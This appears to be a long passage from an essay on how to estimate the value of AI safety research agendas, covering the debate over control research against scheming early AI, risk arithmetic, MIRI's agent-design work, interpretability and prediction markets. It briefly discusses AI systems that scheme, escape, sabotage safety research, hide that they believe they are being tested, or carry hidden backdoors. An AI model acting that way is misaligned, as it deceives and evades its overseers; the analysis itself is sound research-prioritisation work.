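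Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, called the post a reasonable account of control's limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was "quite robustly good" and that sceptics had the burden of showing otherwise. He also wanted control research to cover getting useful work out of scheming systems, and said it would help with some threats that don't involve scheming. Both points make s larger than it is under Wentworth's definition.

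Shlegeris hadn't published a detailed estimate of how important the problem is, partly because he thought the case was intuitively defensible. He also said that an estimate would require forecasting in detail how the development of powerful AI plays out. For instance, an escaped AI might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided building. Preventing the escape would then have prevented the catastrophe, even though it was the superintelligence that killed people.

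That is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but a rough estimate is still worth making. Recommending 20% of the field's effort already depends on some view of how much scheming matters compared with everything else. Even a range of 5% to 50% would have let Wentworth see whether the disagreement was about how much of the risk comes from scheming or about what happens afterward.

About eight months later, Wentworth explained that he hadn't answered because he thought Shlegeris had granted the limitations and replied, in effect, that scheming seemed important anyway. Wentworth acknowledged that he hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's central claim either. He expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth said they "haven't had that debate" and was content to have identified the crux without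 resolving it.

Another commenter argued that Wentworth's disasters don't help a funder decide how to divide money between technical agendas. Several come from reckless executives or clumsy organisations, which no technical agenda addresses, and the others come from researchers fooling themselves, which could ruin any agenda. Wentworth replied that deep technical understanding does help organisations, as in electrical engineering, where leaders and regulators can rely on models that work. The commenter is right that risk that no available agenda can reduce shouldn't affect the ranking. It is much less clear that bad research decisions belong in that category, since some agendas aim to make them less likely.

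### When removing a threat leaves the risk almost unchanged

One reader who liked the two-stage model in Wentworth's post added hypothetical numbers to it. In this example, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if people survive that stage, superintelligence has a 99% chance of causing one. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, so the total risk is 99.1%.

The reader then supposed that $1 billion of control research would halve the early risk, while $1 billion of alignment research would cut the superintelligence risk from 99% to 98%:

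- Halving the early risk raises survival to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%.
- Cutting the superintelligence risk to 98% raises survival to 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%.

The alignment money reduces risk by 0.9 percentage points and the control money by 0.05, so alignment achieves 18 times as much. The reader concluded that both were well worth funding. That holds when they are compared with other uses of charitable money, since the control research averts 500 microdooms, which corresponds to saving 4 million lives at $250 each. But a researcher choosing between the two would clearly pick alignment, which is roughly what Wentworth wanted to show.

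Early AI is the first cause of 10 of the 99.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk, or about 10% of the total. Removing the early risk entirely would lower the total only to 99.0%, because superintelligence would destroy 99 of every 100 futures rescued from early AI. A funder who took s = 0.1 and assumed that success would remove that whole share (e = 1) would expect a reduction of almost 10 points but get only 0.1. The correct e is 0.01, the chance of surviving the later stage.

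How much this weakens the case for control depends on the later risk. Throughout the table, the early risk is 10% and is removed completely.

| Risk from superintelligence | Total risk | Share with early AI as first cause | Fall in total risk if the early risk vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 5 points |
| 10% | 19% | 53% | 9 points |
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 10 points |

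If the later risk from superintelligence is 50%, removing the early risk is worth fifty times as much as if the later risk is 99%. Wentworth expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower people with high probability unless someone solves the technical problems first, and he thinks nobody knows how. Someone who thinks that probability is much lower can accept everything he says about slop and still think control research is valuable.

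The example also assumes that control does nothing to the later risk, but control might reduce it by preventing the sabotage Shlegeris mentions. Suppose control research removes the early risk and also stops scheming systems from corrupting the work on superintelligence, so that the later risk falls from 99% to 98%. Survival then rises from 0.9% to 2%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points. Removing the early risk alone would have added only 0.1 points, and that is the whole gain if early systems are too honest or too incompetent to sabotage anything, as Wentworth expects.

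### The log-odds rule

The reader justified those invented improvements by assuming that $1 billion spent on either problem doubles the odds of surviving it. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% raises the odds of survival from 9:1 to 19:1, and cutting it from 99% to 98% raises them from 1:99 to 2:98. Both changes roughly double the odds, though the first lowers the risk at its stage by five percentage points and the second by one.

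Log-odds put such changes on a common scale. With natural logarithms, the log-odds of catastrophe are

L = ln(R / (1 − R))

Differentiating with respect to R gives

dL/dR = 1/R + 1/(1 − R) = 1 / (R(1 − R))

Turning this upside down gives the rule for a small change:

change in R ≈ R(1 − R) × change in L

Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 makes the odds of catastrophe about 10% smaller. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

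| Baseline risk, R | R(1 − R) | Approximate fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |

The same push in log-odds reduces absolute risk most when the risk is near 50%. At 1% there is little risk to remove, and at 99% catastrophe remains very likely even after a small push. People with different baselines will agree about the relative reduction if they agree on e. If they agree on the change in log-odds instead, the relative reduction is (1 − R) times that change, so a push of 0.1 is a relative reduction of 8% for someone who starts at 20% and 1% for someone who starts at 90%.

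The rule works only for small changes. Going from 99% to 50% lowers the log-odds by about 4.6, for which the rule predicts a fall of under five percentage points instead of 49. The effect also depends on which stage's odds the research changes. In the two-stage example, doubling the odds of surviving early AI improves the overall odds of survival by less than 6%, while doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence doubles the overall odds. Anyone who applies an early-stage doubling to the overall odds will greatly overrate control research.

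The arithmetic also gives no reason to think that $1 billion doubles the odds at both stages. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 99% presumably thinks the problem is very hard, and may expect $1 billion to make almost no difference. If the money cut that risk only from 99% to 98.95%, it would add 0.045 percentage points to the chance of survival, slightly less than it would add if spent on control.

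### Threat models that overlap

The two-stage model gives every catastrophe exactly one first cause, but the categories in real lists of threats can overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". In their survey, 18 of the 24 risks were estimated to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new protections, and the other six at least 5%. These probabilities add up to at least 210%, so the events can't be mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

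The boundary of R is also unclear. If AI progresses rapidly, the median panel member in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey attributes 67% of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI, and if it progresses slowly, about 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own. A pandemic that terrorists plan with AI's help could count as AI risk, biological risk or both, so a funder who compares alignment with pandemic prevention has to avoid counting it twice.

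When agendas address overlapping risks, their values of s can sum to more than 1. Suppose a baseline risk of 20% consists of 8 percentage points that need both a misaligned model and a race that makes its developer release it too soon, 6 from misaligned models without a race, and 6 from misuse. Ending the race would remove 8 points, solving misalignment 14, and preventing misuse 6. The values of s are therefore 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1.4. Each is correct for a funder considering one agenda alone. But a funder who adds the separate values for solving misalignment and ending the race will expect to remove 22 points, when doing both removes only 14.

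Shares can also sum to less than one if each is defined as the fall in risk from removing one threat alone. In the two-stage example, removing only the early risk lowers total risk by 0.1 points, and removing only the superintelligence risk lowers it by 89.1. The other 9.9 points are futures in which early AI would cause a catastrophe and superintelligence would cause one if early AI didn't. Preventing catastrophe in those futures takes both agendas.

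One remedy is to sort futures into categories that can't overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates futures with a specified AI catastrophe from futures without one, where people might still gradually and permanently lose control of their institutions. The same mechanisms can operate in both categories, because the multiplication rule for probabilities doesn't require them to be independent. For example, if the catastrophe has a 30% chance and permanently ruins humanity's prospects in a third of cases, it contributes 10 percentage points of risk. If a tenth of the remaining 70% end in gradual loss of control, they add 7 points, for a total of 17.

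An agenda may still address risk in both categories. If it addresses 8 of the 10 points from catastrophes and 2 of the 7 from gradual loss of control, s is 10/17, or about 0.59. This method takes two judgements instead of one, but it counts each future once, and people who disagree about s can find out which kind of future is the source of their disagreement.

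## Estimating success from an agenda's own assumptions

An evaluator can build the next factor, the success probability p, from the inside by deciding what counts as success, listing what has to be true for that to happen, and giving each item a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones hold:

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Christiano's two bets for ARC have this form, since the second is about how hard explanations are to find if they exist. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made a similar estimate for a much more abstract agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published his probabilities and reasons, and MIRI replied.

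### A theorem, a method, or a method in time

Researchers can mean very different things by success. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI distinguished several stages. In his example, researchers first have to recognise the open problem of making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch. Then they solve it for an idealised system with unlimited computing power. "Much later" they find a solution that works with whatever machine learning techniques developers are using by then.

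With invented probabilities, the answers come out far apart:

| What counts as success | Chance, given the row above | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an idealised system | 50% | 50% |
| A method that works on real systems | 30% | 15% |
| A method that is ready before developers need it | 40% | 6% |

Only the 6% figure corresponds to p in the formula. A researcher who says "50%" and a funder who says "6%" may agree about everything in the table.

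### MIRI's research and the case for it

MIRI is a nonprofit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its "highly reliable agent design" work, or HRAD, tried to describe the basics of reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way", as Dewey (2017) put it in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. It covered four main topics:

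- Logical uncertainty: someone who can't compute a distant digit of π should think it as likely to be 5 as 3. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. Mathematics already determines the digit, so the probability that it is 5 has to be 0 or 1.
- Decision theory: two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or betray the other. Each should reason that if it cooperates, its copy will too. But a deterministic program will only ever do one of the two, so it has to consider what would follow from something logically impossible.
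- Reflection: an AI that designs a more powerful successor needs grounds to trust the successor's reasoning without being able to simulate it.
- World models: an AI runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, and the standard theories place the reasoner outside.

Ideally, the answers would fit together into a full description of an AI pursuing a goal in the world, regardless of how much computing power it would need. The closest existing description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Dewey agreed with most, and perhaps all, of MIRI's complaints about AIXI and similar theories.

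He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for HRAD, then fell back on a simple one. The simple case is that advanced AI will have a huge impact, that people may be unable to intervene past some point, that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

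Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary in the comments but rephrased the last step. He worried that early design choices that look small could make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared these to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce an AI that didn't work at all. Another likely result was an AI so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it, but wouldn't know how to fix it in a reasonable time. On his account, HRAD could succeed by helping a team in that position, even if it never guaranteed safety.

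### Dewey's three numbers

Dewey gave HRAD about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems. He put the chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI at about 20% if they did relatively little other alignment research, and about 10% if they did a reasonable amount. He considered the 10% figure the one that mattered for decisions.

His main evidence for the 25% was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI, which was close in spirit to HRAD, didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. If HRAD were going to apply to advanced AI, he would have expected some early results to apply to current AI. He also suspected that the finished descriptions would need too much computing power, and that any practical approximation might lose the properties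 that made them attractive.

Soares answered that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory engineers use all the time. Those examples show that abstract theory can be useful, but they don't quite answer Dewey's point, because Bayes's theorem isn't a complete description of any AI system. Dewey allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and suggested testing whether a theory of logical uncertainty might help explain how the Go-playing program AlphaGo could fail, since AlphaGo in effect guesses the results of calculations too long to carry out.

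Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017. Suppose Dewey gave that possibility even odds, with a 45% chance that HRAD applies if it is true and 5% if it is false, which averages to 25%. Someone who became convinced that machine learning like that of 2017 would produce advanced AI first would have to cut the estimate to 5%, without having learned anything new about the mathematics. Dewey didn't publish such a split, but Open Philanthropy had reported in 2016 that its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

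If HRAD can help only where it applies, Dewey's estimates of a 25% chance that it applies and a 20% chance that it helps significantly imply an 80% chance of significant help given that it applies. But he reached 20% by considering low applicability together with HRAD's shortage of advocates among AI researchers, and he took that shortage partly as a sign of low applicability. An evaluator who lowers the probability that HRAD applies because of the shortage, then multiplies by another fraction for "few advocates", counts the same evidence twice.

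A bigger gap is that the 20% and the 10% are both conditional on HRAD reaching "a high level of maturity", and Dewey gave no probability for that. If HRAD had a 30% chance of maturing in time, his 10% would become 3%. One commenter ignored the condition, took the 10% as the chance of HRAD being "instrumental to an existential win", and concluded that as many people as were available should work on it. The evidence on maturity was also discouraging. Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and compared the output it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

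### How other research halves the estimate

The drop from 20% to 10% comes from Dewey's view of the alternatives. He was most hopeful about training AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. Even a vague understanding of people is enough for an AI to know that they wouldn't approve of it killing the user, and an AI that is roughly right about what people approve of will ask them what to do instead of manipulating them.

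Dewey wrote "75%?" beside the claim that other research looks more promising than HRAD. If that means a 75% chance that other research works and leaves HRAD nothing to add, HRAD matters only in the remaining quarter of cases, and 20% should fall to 5%. Dewey's figure is twice that. Let k be the fraction of HRAD's help that successful alternatives would replace:

0.2 × (1 − 0.75k) = 0.1, so k = 2/3

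On this reading, the alternatives replace only about two-thirds of what HRAD would contribute. This fits Dewey's remark elsewhere in the post that parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary to make the human-based approach reliable, though he thought this unlikely.

The same 10% could also arise if the chance that the alternatives work depends on whether HRAD would help. HRAD may be most useful in the futures where learning from people fails. Suppose the alternatives have a 75% chance of working overall but only a 50% chance in the futures where HRAD would help. Then 20% falls to 10%, even if their success would make HRAD completely unnecessary. Dewey's numbers are also rough (he writes "something like" and "around"), and "looks more promising" doesn't mean "will work", so we can't tell from the numbers which explanation he had in mind.

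Several commenters thought he was too optimistic about the alternatives. One estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and might look better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that many of the problems people found in them would also arise in MIRI's approach.

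This argument matters less to p than one might expect:

| Chance that other research works | HRAD's chance of helping if k = 1 | If k = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | 18% | 19% |

Even complete pessimism about everything else can't raise Dewey's 10% above 20%. Yet Dewey thought that his main disagreement with MIRI might be about whether other work could make up for a lack of progress on HRAD, which MIRI's researchers considered very unlikely. This disagreement can still have a large effect because, as with ARC, pessimism about other research also raises R. Someone who thinks the alternatives will fail might double Dewey's 10% and also raise R from 20% to 80%, which would make HRAD eight times as valuable.

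### What the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm shows

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review recent MIRI papers. They mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper in which MIRI's researchers extended a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, so that it could reason about programs that check proofs about other programs, and so on to any chosen depth. An outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

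The advisers' doubts about that paper concerned its relevance. One expected future AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only occasionally, so the problem probably wouldn't arise. Soares replied that if rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work either. Another adviser, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), assessed two parts of p separately. This adviser found the paper's assumptions "moderately less plausible" than those behind some other safety work, but found the case for its relevance "significantly stronger" if the assumptions held. These differences can cancel. For example, a 15% chance that the assumptions hold and a 40% chance of relevance if they do give 6%, the same as 20% and 30%. The adviser rated the paper "fairly typical" in promise.

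How much such reviews should lower p depends on how reviewers would have reacted to good research. Before the reviews, Soares gave a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate one paper on logical uncertainty "good", and 8% for another, because he expected them not to see what the papers were for. Suppose an evaluator starts at 25% and thinks discouraging reviews are 80% likely if HRAD is applicable and 95% likely if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the evaluator's estimate should then fall only to 22%. If discouraging reviews were just 40% likely for applicable research, the estimate should fall to 12%.

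Dewey had reasons to prefer something like the second calculation. The reviewers described the papers accurately and sometimes admired them, which would be less likely if an unfamiliar style had put them off. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction. But he admitted that MIRI's decision theory was an awkward comparison. It had few advocates among philosophers, yet he was confident that it was a significant advance and attributed their indifference to social dynamics and poor communication. He treated the two cases differently because a few philosophers he knew had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of nothing equivalent for HRAD as a contribution to AI.

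The choice of advisers could also have biased the result. A commenter pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another replied that one of them, Christiano, had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside MIRI. Open Philanthropy noted that he had thought about these questions the longest of the four and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, which is some reason to discount the others' scepticism.

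Dewey wasn't sure how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind. Later in 2017, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, largely because of this review. It had recommended $500,000 the year before. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the review had strengthened the case for a more modest claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

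### Clearer concepts as the goal

Dewey's 25% is about complete descriptions, which many of HRAD's defenders say they don't need. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four cases for the research. The most modest is that the research will be of some use. Another is "deconfusion", the hope that researchers who understand agency better will be able to predict, avoid and fix safety problems. The other two need an exact theory, either to build at least one safe AI from scratch or to predict what any AI will do, however it was built.

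Each case needs its own list of assumptions. The case for building an AI from scratch assumes that an exact theory of rationality exists, that researchers can find it and that it helps with alignment. The deconfusion case assumes only that a better understanding helps, even if it is inexact. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher arguing for the prediction case, although critics, perhaps including Dewey, seemed to have it in mind. MIRI's Abram Demski doubted that there was a "true rationality" to discover. He worked on these problems because he was still confused about them, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. MIRI's *2018 Update* made deconfusion the explicit aim of its new research.

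A commenter on Dewey's post suggested a goal in between. Software in which several processes change the same data at once is hard to get right. Engineers can use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to specify some properties of such software without describing the whole program. For example, they can specify that every process waiting for a resource eventually gets it. HRAD might likewise give developers an exact way to state some of what they want from an AI.

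Rice and Manheim cite the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argues that inexact theories are useful only for things built directly on top of them, whereas an idea about rational agency would affect an advanced AI only indirectly, through machine learning. Other critics argue that work on machine learning safety also clears up confusion, so HRAD isn't obviously the best way to clear it up.

People still disagree about whether an exact theory exists. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, one reader says that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Richard Ngo answers that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. These examples are a reason not to put the probability of an exact theory near zero, but they can't justify a high one, because a list of famous successes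 omits the subjects that stayed messy. Ngo grants that there are some. In the same discussion, an early contributor to MIRI's kind of research says that it has little connection to the AI systems people are now developing, and calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

Aiming for clarity raises p. Yudkowsky counted the first proposal for making an AI indifferent to its off switch as progress even though it "completely failed to work", because anyone who had seen it fail would know that the problem was still open. By that standard, MIRI had already succeeded several times. But e is lower, as it is for any modest goal, and here it is also harder to estimate. An 80% chance of a clarification that removes 1% of the addressed risk is worth the same as a 2% chance of a theory that removes 40%. Anyone who defends the research on grounds of clarity should therefore be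 able to say what a developer would do differently because of it. For example, a developer who knows that the off-switch proposal failed won't rely on it. For much of the work on logical uncertainty, it is less obvious what a developer would do differently.

### Respected researchers as a floor

Dewey had doubts about HRAD, but he considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about existential risk from AI, and some of them were far more optimistic about HRAD than he was. He wrote that this significantly raised the minimum credence he was willing to give it. He thought it would be a mistake to put only 1% credence on their views being closer to the truth than his.

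An evaluator can express this as a weighted average, where w is the chance that the other side is right:

credence = w × their estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dewey's own arguments had led him to 3% and MIRI's researchers would have said 80%. If w, the weight on their view, is 10%, the average is 10.7%, and about three-quarters of that comes from their view. If w is 1%, the average is 3.8%. An estimate of about 10% could therefore depend more on respect for particular people than on any argument about axioms.

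Giving them some weight is reasonable, because Dewey expected parts of his own assessment to be wrong and MIRI's researchers had thought about the subject for much longer than nearly anyone else. A floor also suits his decision, because he wanted enough HRAD work to continue that people would find out if it was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

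This argument for a floor is much less sound as a way to rank agendas. MIRI's researchers chose HRAD because they believed in it, but thoughtful people believe in most agendas, so a floor for one requires a floor for the rest. MIRI's researchers had a good record of recognising the risk early, which is a different skill from judging whether a mathematical theory will apply to real machines. The views of the four technical advisers deserved some weight on the same grounds, and most of them were sceptical of HRAD.

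The rule also favours agendas with confident proponents. At a weight of 10%, an agenda whose researchers put its chance of success at 80% gets an estimate of at least 8%, however weak the evaluator finds the arguments. Christiano gives ARC's ambitious goals about a 10% chance, so their minimum would be only about 1%.

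## Checking success estimates against outside evidence

Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC and Dewey's 10% estimate for HRAD each come from one person reasoning about the research itself. Either could be badly wrong, and nobody will find out for years. In the meantime, an evaluator can look at how similar agendas turned out, what people will bet on this one's success, how well existing methods perform, and how accurately forecasters have judged how much time is left.

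### What became of earlier agendas

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough that their success rate can serve as a first guess. At least three well-known alignment agendas had goals about as ambitious as ARC's.

The first is MIRI's. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff reported that they now thought human-level AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had believed. MIRI then shifted much of its effort from HRAD to a set of new research directions. *2020 updates and strategy* (MIRI, 2020) reports "limited progress" on these and quotes Soares as saying that they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep them as the main focus. That verdict covered only the new directions, and other MIRI researchers continued mathematical work on agency. But Soares and Yudkowsky came to feel that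 their past alignment research had failed, because it was progressing too slowly for the time they thought was left. By January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, 2024).

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he took the same line of research to Anthropic. The team's end is weak evidence about whether the problem was solvable in four years, but it shows that p has to include the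 chance that the sponsor keeps supporting the work. If a plan has a 30% chance of working with full support and a 60% chance of keeping that support, p is 18%. ARC's two bets are about mathematics and computation, so an evaluator who multiplied only their probabilities would leave out the chance of losing support.

The third agenda aimed to explain neural networks completely. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and thought that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives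 reasons unrelated to that difficulty. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers catch less by reading what they write. Models had also misbehaved in the real world, and that behavior needed explaining. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

None of the three reached its stated goal, but the third produced something useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another model's internal numbers into a written description and a second to turn the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original numbers. Anthropic's auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and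 found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A strict count is therefore zero successes out of three, and a generous count is at least one. Either is usable if the effect, e, is estimated for the same definition of success. The generous count goes with the e of a helpful but unreliable monitor. Some successes shouldn't count at all. For example, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. That achievement made a model better at its job but did nothing to show whether a model was dangerous.

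The goal of complete explanation is also still viable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata had previously found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Knowing what each neuron does is still far from explaining what they all do together, but anyone who recorded this agenda as a failure in 2026 may have to revise that judgment.

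### What three failures can show

Suppose we accept the strict count and treat the three agendas as independent. If each had a 10% chance of success, all three would fail 73% of the time (0.9³). That figure would be 94% if each had a 2% chance, and 12.5% if each had a 50% chance. The record is therefore decent evidence against giving a typical ambitious agenda even odds, but it is hardly any help in distinguishing 10% from 2%. Most of the argument about ARC and HRAD is within that range, and the answer changes by a factor of five across it. If the true success rate were 10%, it would take 29 agendas for the chance of all of them failing to drop below one in twenty.

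The way these cases were selected is a worse problem than their small number. People remember these agendas because large organisations announced them and then changed course in public. When an agenda works, it tends to become normal practice, and people stop thinking of it as an agenda. Training models on people's ratings, which Christiano helped invent, began as alignment research and is now how developers train models. If it belongs on the list, one agenda in four has succeeded. There must also be small projects that ended when a grant ran out and that nobody wrote about. These omissions bias the count in opposite directions, and I know of no list complete enough to show which matters more.

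ARC also has no obvious reference class. It could be classed as an ambitious alignment agenda (none of three succeeded), a project led by an inventor of a standard training method (one of one succeeded), or an attempt to build a mathematical theory for engineers to use (nobody has counted the successes).

Drug development provides an example of a usable reference class. The American trade association BIO and its partners followed 9,704 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 and counted how many passed each stage.

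| Stage | Share that pass | Share of starters still going |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly a test of safety in a small group | 52.0% | 52% |
| Phase II, a first test of whether the drug works in patients | 28.9% | 15% |
| Phase III, a large trial | 57.8% | 8.7% |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 7.9% |

A company whose drug has just passed Phase II can start from a 52% chance of approval and adjust for whatever is special about the drug. This works because there are thousands of cases, the stages mean roughly the same thing for every company, and a regulator decides which drugs succeed. The estimate still depends heavily on the choice of reference class. About 24% of drugs for blood diseases that entered Phase I reached approval, compared with only about 5% of cancer drugs.

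The 7.9% rate shouldn't be applied to alignment, because it depends on how promising a compound has to look before a company will pay for a trial, and alignment funders have no comparable threshold. They could still adopt drug development's practice of defining stages in advance and recording which projects pass.

Anthropic has started to do something like this for safety engineering. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by 1 January 2027, and it met it on 6 October 2026. One such result means little, especially when the company judges its own success. Fifty results, with percentages in place of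 "moderate confidence", would show whether its researchers' 60% predictions come true about 60% of the time. They still wouldn't show much about a goal like ARC's, which is much harder and has no similar predecessors.

### A market on ARC's research

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price serves as a probability. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the market *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* was at 26% in September 2025. A heuristic argument, in ARC's sense, makes a conclusion reasonable without proving it.

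The market resolves YES if it is clear on 1 January 2027 that the research has "substantially advanced" alignment. Its creator listed several ways for that to happen:

- The research leads to a broadly applicable way of getting models to reveal what they know, or of noticing when a model produces a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because somebody will tamper with the camera.
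- It leads to a method of verifying models that is the best available in some important respect.
- ARC formalises heuristic arguments successfully, and a large AI developer says publicly that the theory is central to part of its research.
- The agenda fails, but work that it produced or directly inspired makes such an advance.
- Christiano publicly says something to the effect that the research substantially advanced alignment.

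The market resolves NO if the mathematics works but nobody considers it directly applicable or central to alignment. It also resolves NO if the only result is a detection technique that works in toy settings but can't find hidden backdoors in Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The creator promised not to bet because the judgement is partly subjective.

The 26% is compatible with Christiano's 10% because the two numbers are about different events. A useful by-product or a favourable remark from Christiano would be enough for the market to resolve YES, though neither comes close to ARC's ambitious goals. If ARC reached those goals in 2029, the market would already have resolved NO. Someone who thought ARC had no chance of full success by 2027 could still sensibly have bought YES at 26%.

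Traders could disagree about whether ARC's existing work already meets the terms. One might call its algorithm for random networks the best verification method available in an important respect, and another might call it a toy. Most people would probably agree with the second, since the algorithm doesn't yet handle trained networks, and that makes NO much more likely.

A simpler reason to give the price little weight is that the market had five traders and 51 mana. Manifold gave each new user 1,000 mana at the time, so a single newcomer could have moved the price a long way.

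A second market, Manifold's *Will the problem of heuristic arguments still be an open problem by 2026?*, had better-defined terms. It was about whether some procedure can accept the intuitively valid heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones, a question from an ARC paper. According to Manifold, the market attracted 17 traders and resolved YES after ARC's Jacob Hilton confirmed that the problem was unsolved. A commenter still had to distinguish several meanings of "solved". For example, a procedure might work only for finite objects such as circuits, or it might work for everything but take far too long to run. The second kind of procedure would settle the mathematical question but be no use to a developer. A well-defined market on the theorem can therefore be little help in estimating p, which depends on a method that works on real systems in time.

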